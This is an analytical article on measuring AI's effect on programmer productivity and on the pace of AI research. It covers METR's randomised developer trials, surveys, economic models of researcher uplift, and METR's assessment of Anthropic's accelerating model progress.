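The developer from LessWrong said they lost time by looking at social media while waiting for a reply and staying there long after the model had finished, though they did this less during the trial. They had also held back from the study tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and had found large, open-ended projects hard to package for it. By July 2025 the models had improved so much that the developer found it hard to believe AI was still slowing them down.

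### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them newer and smaller than those in the first trial. METR again randomised each task but cut the pay to $50 an hour.

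The table converts the changes in time into coding speedups, where anything below 1x is a slowdown. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Change in time | Coding speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
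| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

The estimate for the returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size. However, both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mistakenly describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged", perhaps because METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took less time.

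Its main reason is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks missing from a study differ from those in it. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected to benefit most. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

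The developers who stayed didn't always finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do by hand, and one finished none of them. People running several agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR therefore believes its estimates are probably too low. It also notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But even a few missing tasks can bias the estimate a lot if AI speeds them up enough. Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on nine tenths of a developer's work, and the developer keeps the remaining tenth, on which AI is ten times faster, out of the trial. The trial would measure a 6% saving, although the true saving was 14%.

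TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found an average speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the data were missing and that AI helped more in the missing half, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a rough attempt to show how selection could affect the result. The estimate extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to submit, which may not have included any like the one that took two hours instead of 20.

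METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which each participant uses AI for all tasks or for none. The all-or-none design would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but would probably deter even more of the keenest AI users. Such experiments may also become more expensive as AI improves, because the extra time needed to do tasks by hand will grow. The follow-up tested tools from late 2025 onwards, so its results are a poor guide to the agents available in late 2026.

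### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid these difficulties because nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about the value of their work in three ways. One question was how many copies of them, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median reported gains were between 1.4x and 2x for value and 3x for speed.

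Respondents also estimated their value gain at other dates. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is at the top of Ruthenis's range of 10–30%, which suggests that his guess was close to what programmers would have said. However, he was guessing at a whole-job gain, which by METR's reasoning would be somewhat smaller than the value gain. Respondents were also recalling early 2025 a year later, and may have remembered it as less productive because the tools had improved so much since.

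The sample was unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent figures but did not. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests a sincere belief in large benefits. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the value of extra output.

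METR examined seven people who had reported value gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. The last two had not given enough detail to judge. This was the closest any of these studies came to meeting Ruthenis's request to see what the tenfold programmers had made.

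METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. METR leans towards the first explanation.

Task substitution can make speed gains look larger than they are. METR makes a related point about an estimate from Claude transcripts, which put the time saved at 80%. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so they may not save as much time on the rest of their work. METR's second trial had the opposite bias, because it was missing some of the tasks that suited AI best.

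People may also mistake ease for speed. Some participants in the first trial said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards, although the group as a whole had been slower with AI.

Other drawbacks appear later or affect colleagues, as one of Ruthenis's respondents had suspected. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. Developers asked about their own speed could easily leave out these drawbacks.

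Developers misjudged AI's effect by 40 percentage points in early 2025, but subtracting that amount would be the wrong way to correct for these errors. METR knows of no other study that measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people. Most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, so part of the gap between their results probably reflects real improvement in AI.

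## From faster coding to faster AI research

Ruthenis had forecast that whole-job gains would stay at 10–30% until AI could manage long projects by itself, and *A Bear Case* explains why he thought larger models wouldn't be enough. He thought LLMs solved problems whose solutions resembled something in their training data, but lost track of a task once it had moved far from anything they had memorised. He gave the example of software agents, which broke down when a codebase became complex enough. Newer models had memorised more templates and could keep going for longer, but he thought progress was far too slow.

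Ruthenis expected LLMs to raise productivity mainly as tools. He thought a senior developer using AI might match one with a team of juniors, even if the AI couldn't finish a project alone. He expected no "autonomous 10x engineers" from the existing approach. He also predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would not generalise far beyond areas where answers are easy to check, or set off a loop of rapid self-improvement in other areas.

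### Why forecasters care

AI companies need software to prepare data, train models and run experiments. If LLMs help them write it faster, they may produce better LLMs sooner, and those LLMs may speed up the next round of work. This loop is the main reason people who forecast AI progress care how fast programmers work. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

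The loop can also weaken, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company may then need ever more research effort just to keep its pace. Whether faster coding dramatically speeds up AI progress therefore depends on how large the coding gain is inside the AI companies and how much of AI research is limited by something other than coding.

### From code to research

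Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Ruthenis had excluded such counts because the extra code might be padding. In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from Anthropic's figure. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. An uplift of 2x is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

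The simplest version of the model uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to relate output to two inputs:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *N* stays the same and code output rises by a factor of *M*, research output rises by a factor of *M*^β. If researchers spent half their time coding and code output rises 8x, research output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

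Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function. A higher elasticity means that code can more easily replace the other work.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed to explain 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
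| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Each row gives a different possible explanation for the same eightfold rise in code output. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so writing eight times as much code requires an enormous speedup, which also frees most of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a speedup of about 4x is enough. The uplift hardly changes between rows, partly by luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect on it when code output rises by about 7.4x, which is close to 8x.

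The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, and kept it fixed for simplicity. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9x, and 70% would give 4.3x.

Kwa's main concerns are that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most, and that it tends to use more lines to do the same thing. Adjusting for the first lowers the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x. On the second, data from ten developers in METR's first trial suggest that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines, an estimate Kwa calls sketchy. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the rise in real code output from 8x to 4.4x, and the two adjustments together lower the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

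However, padding can't easily explain when the increase happened. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the later models are not much wordier.

Some of the new code may be for additional tasks that are barely worth doing, which is another case of task substitution. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun, contrary to the model's assumption that they divide their time to best advance their research.

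Kwa thinks only very large effects of this kind would bring the uplift below 2x, and gives a central estimate of about 2.5x, but notes that others at METR disagree. The effects could combine, however. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is worthless, the amount of useful code has risen only 2.2x and the uplift is about 1.5x. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also sped up the rest of the job by 1.3x, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

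### From researchers to AI progress

To get from researcher uplift to the pace of AI progress, one also has to account for the computing power that experiments need. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a rough formula, which Kwa quotes:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up AI progress by 1.77x, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x speeds it up by about 1.66x. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5x. Neither Greenblatt nor Kwa put Ruthenis's guess into the formula, but to illustrate, a gain of 1.1x to 1.3x for every researcher would speed up AI progress by only 1.05x to 1.16x. If Ruthenis was right about AI companies too, the effect of better coding tools on AI progress would have been almost too small to detect.

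In practice, compute grows, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year. By the same formula, that raises research output by about 1.6x a year even without any speedup from AI. AI progress can therefore be rapid even when AI contributes little to it.

The formula helps to reconcile two of Anthropic's reports from spring 2026. In a March survey, the median employee estimated a 4x gain in output. In April, the company wrote in the documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It said the acceleration was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa's 2.8x is compatible with that statement, but the employees' 4x would give an acceleration of 2.1x. Either they overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial had, or labour matters less than Greenblatt's exponent implies.

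### Forecasts and early results

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined a leading AI company whose algorithmic progress was 50% faster by early 2026 because of AI assistants. Greenblatt was more cautious. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI.)

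In early 2026 outsiders had little to check these forecasts against. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

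In May, METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but thought its evidence inadequate. The survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it a poor guide to the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before then.

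By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the company's report was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the report's leading indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have pictured a much smaller speedup.

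### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had seen the private report as part of a larger investigation. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

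METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

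The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4x. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that the unreleased internal models are hard to fit into that account.

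METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

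Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. The redacted material may be stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, but METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

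Greenblatt's forecast looks too low compared with these results, though perhaps not by much. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.9x, its contribution was about 1.7x. If the all-developer figure of 1.4x is more accurate, the same calculation gives 1.3x, the top of his range. Mowshowitz considers the main estimate several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR measured overall gains in capability and the scenario's 50% referred only to algorithms.

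### How much of the acceleration is AI's?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more compute so they can test their extra ideas. Tadepalli argues that this additional compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because training a large model and running experiments are different uses of computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, if researcher uplift and experimental compute both double, progress doubles too, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain and compute for the rest. Applying labour's share to METR's 80% would reduce AI's share to about 44%.

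Part of the disagreement, though, is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute without faster researchers to use it, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the faster researchers. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting the effects of a government limit on research compute, which is one of the policies he says his argument favours.

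Better public data could settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the labs divide their computing power. Anthropic published a first set of its own figures and said it planned to let independent evaluators verify such measurements.

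### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

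In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the published findings showed that it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

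On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. An expectation is enough under the policy, so the statement doesn't mean Anthropic measured a doubling caused by AI.

### What a doubling implies about programmers

AP (2026) summarised METR's result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured how fast the models improved, so the result does not show that the company's programmers became twice as productive. Models can start improving faster for reasons unrelated to anyone's working speed. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models are trained to work through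 a problem at length before answering, and a new training method like this can raise benchmark scores even if its inventors write code no faster than before.

Inferring how much researchers have sped up from how much faster models are improving requires further assumptions, which strongly affect Cotra's result. A model's capabilities come from both its training compute and the efficiency of its software. If the two normally contribute equally to progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra estimates the software speedup at about 2.5x to 3x, and widens the range to 2x to 3x because of uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

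Researchers are in turn only one input to better software. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or about 4x to 9x. A company that improves its software faster also runs out of easy improvements sooner, so it needs a growing uplift to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10x.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of around 12x, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. This agreement is weak support because technical workers have greatly overestimated their own gains before. The calculation is also sensitive to its exponents. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a software speedup of 2.5x to 3x requires an uplift of 5x to 7x, without allowing for improvements getting harder to find. Kwa's figure of 3.5x for a doubling is lower still because Kwa applied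 the formula to AI progress as a whole, without first separating out training compute.

Even a more modest reading of METR's result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 10–30% at Anthropic. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Greenblatt's formula gives a required uplift of about 1.5x, assuming no extra compute. To reach Ruthenis's range, one has to choose an analysis near the bottom of METR's 1.1x to 2.9x range or, as Tadepalli does, attribute more of the increase to experimental compute.

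But none of these uplifts is an estimate for programmers in general. Anthropic's researchers use models that nobody else has, with far more computing power per person than an ordinary firm would provide. Their uplift also includes any help AI gives with designing experiments and interpreting results, which may have little to do with coding. The 349 technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026, who mostly worked elsewhere, reported median value gains of 1.4x to 2x.

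The improvement METR measured was also in well-specified tasks, where Ruthenis had expected reinforcement learning to succeed. It therefore doesn't test his prediction that AI would stay weak where answers are hard to check, and Epoch AI warns that such tasks may not have sped up as much. The eightfold rise in merged code is harder to reconcile with his predictions, since Anthropic's codebase is presumably the kind of large, complicated project on which he had expected agents to fail.
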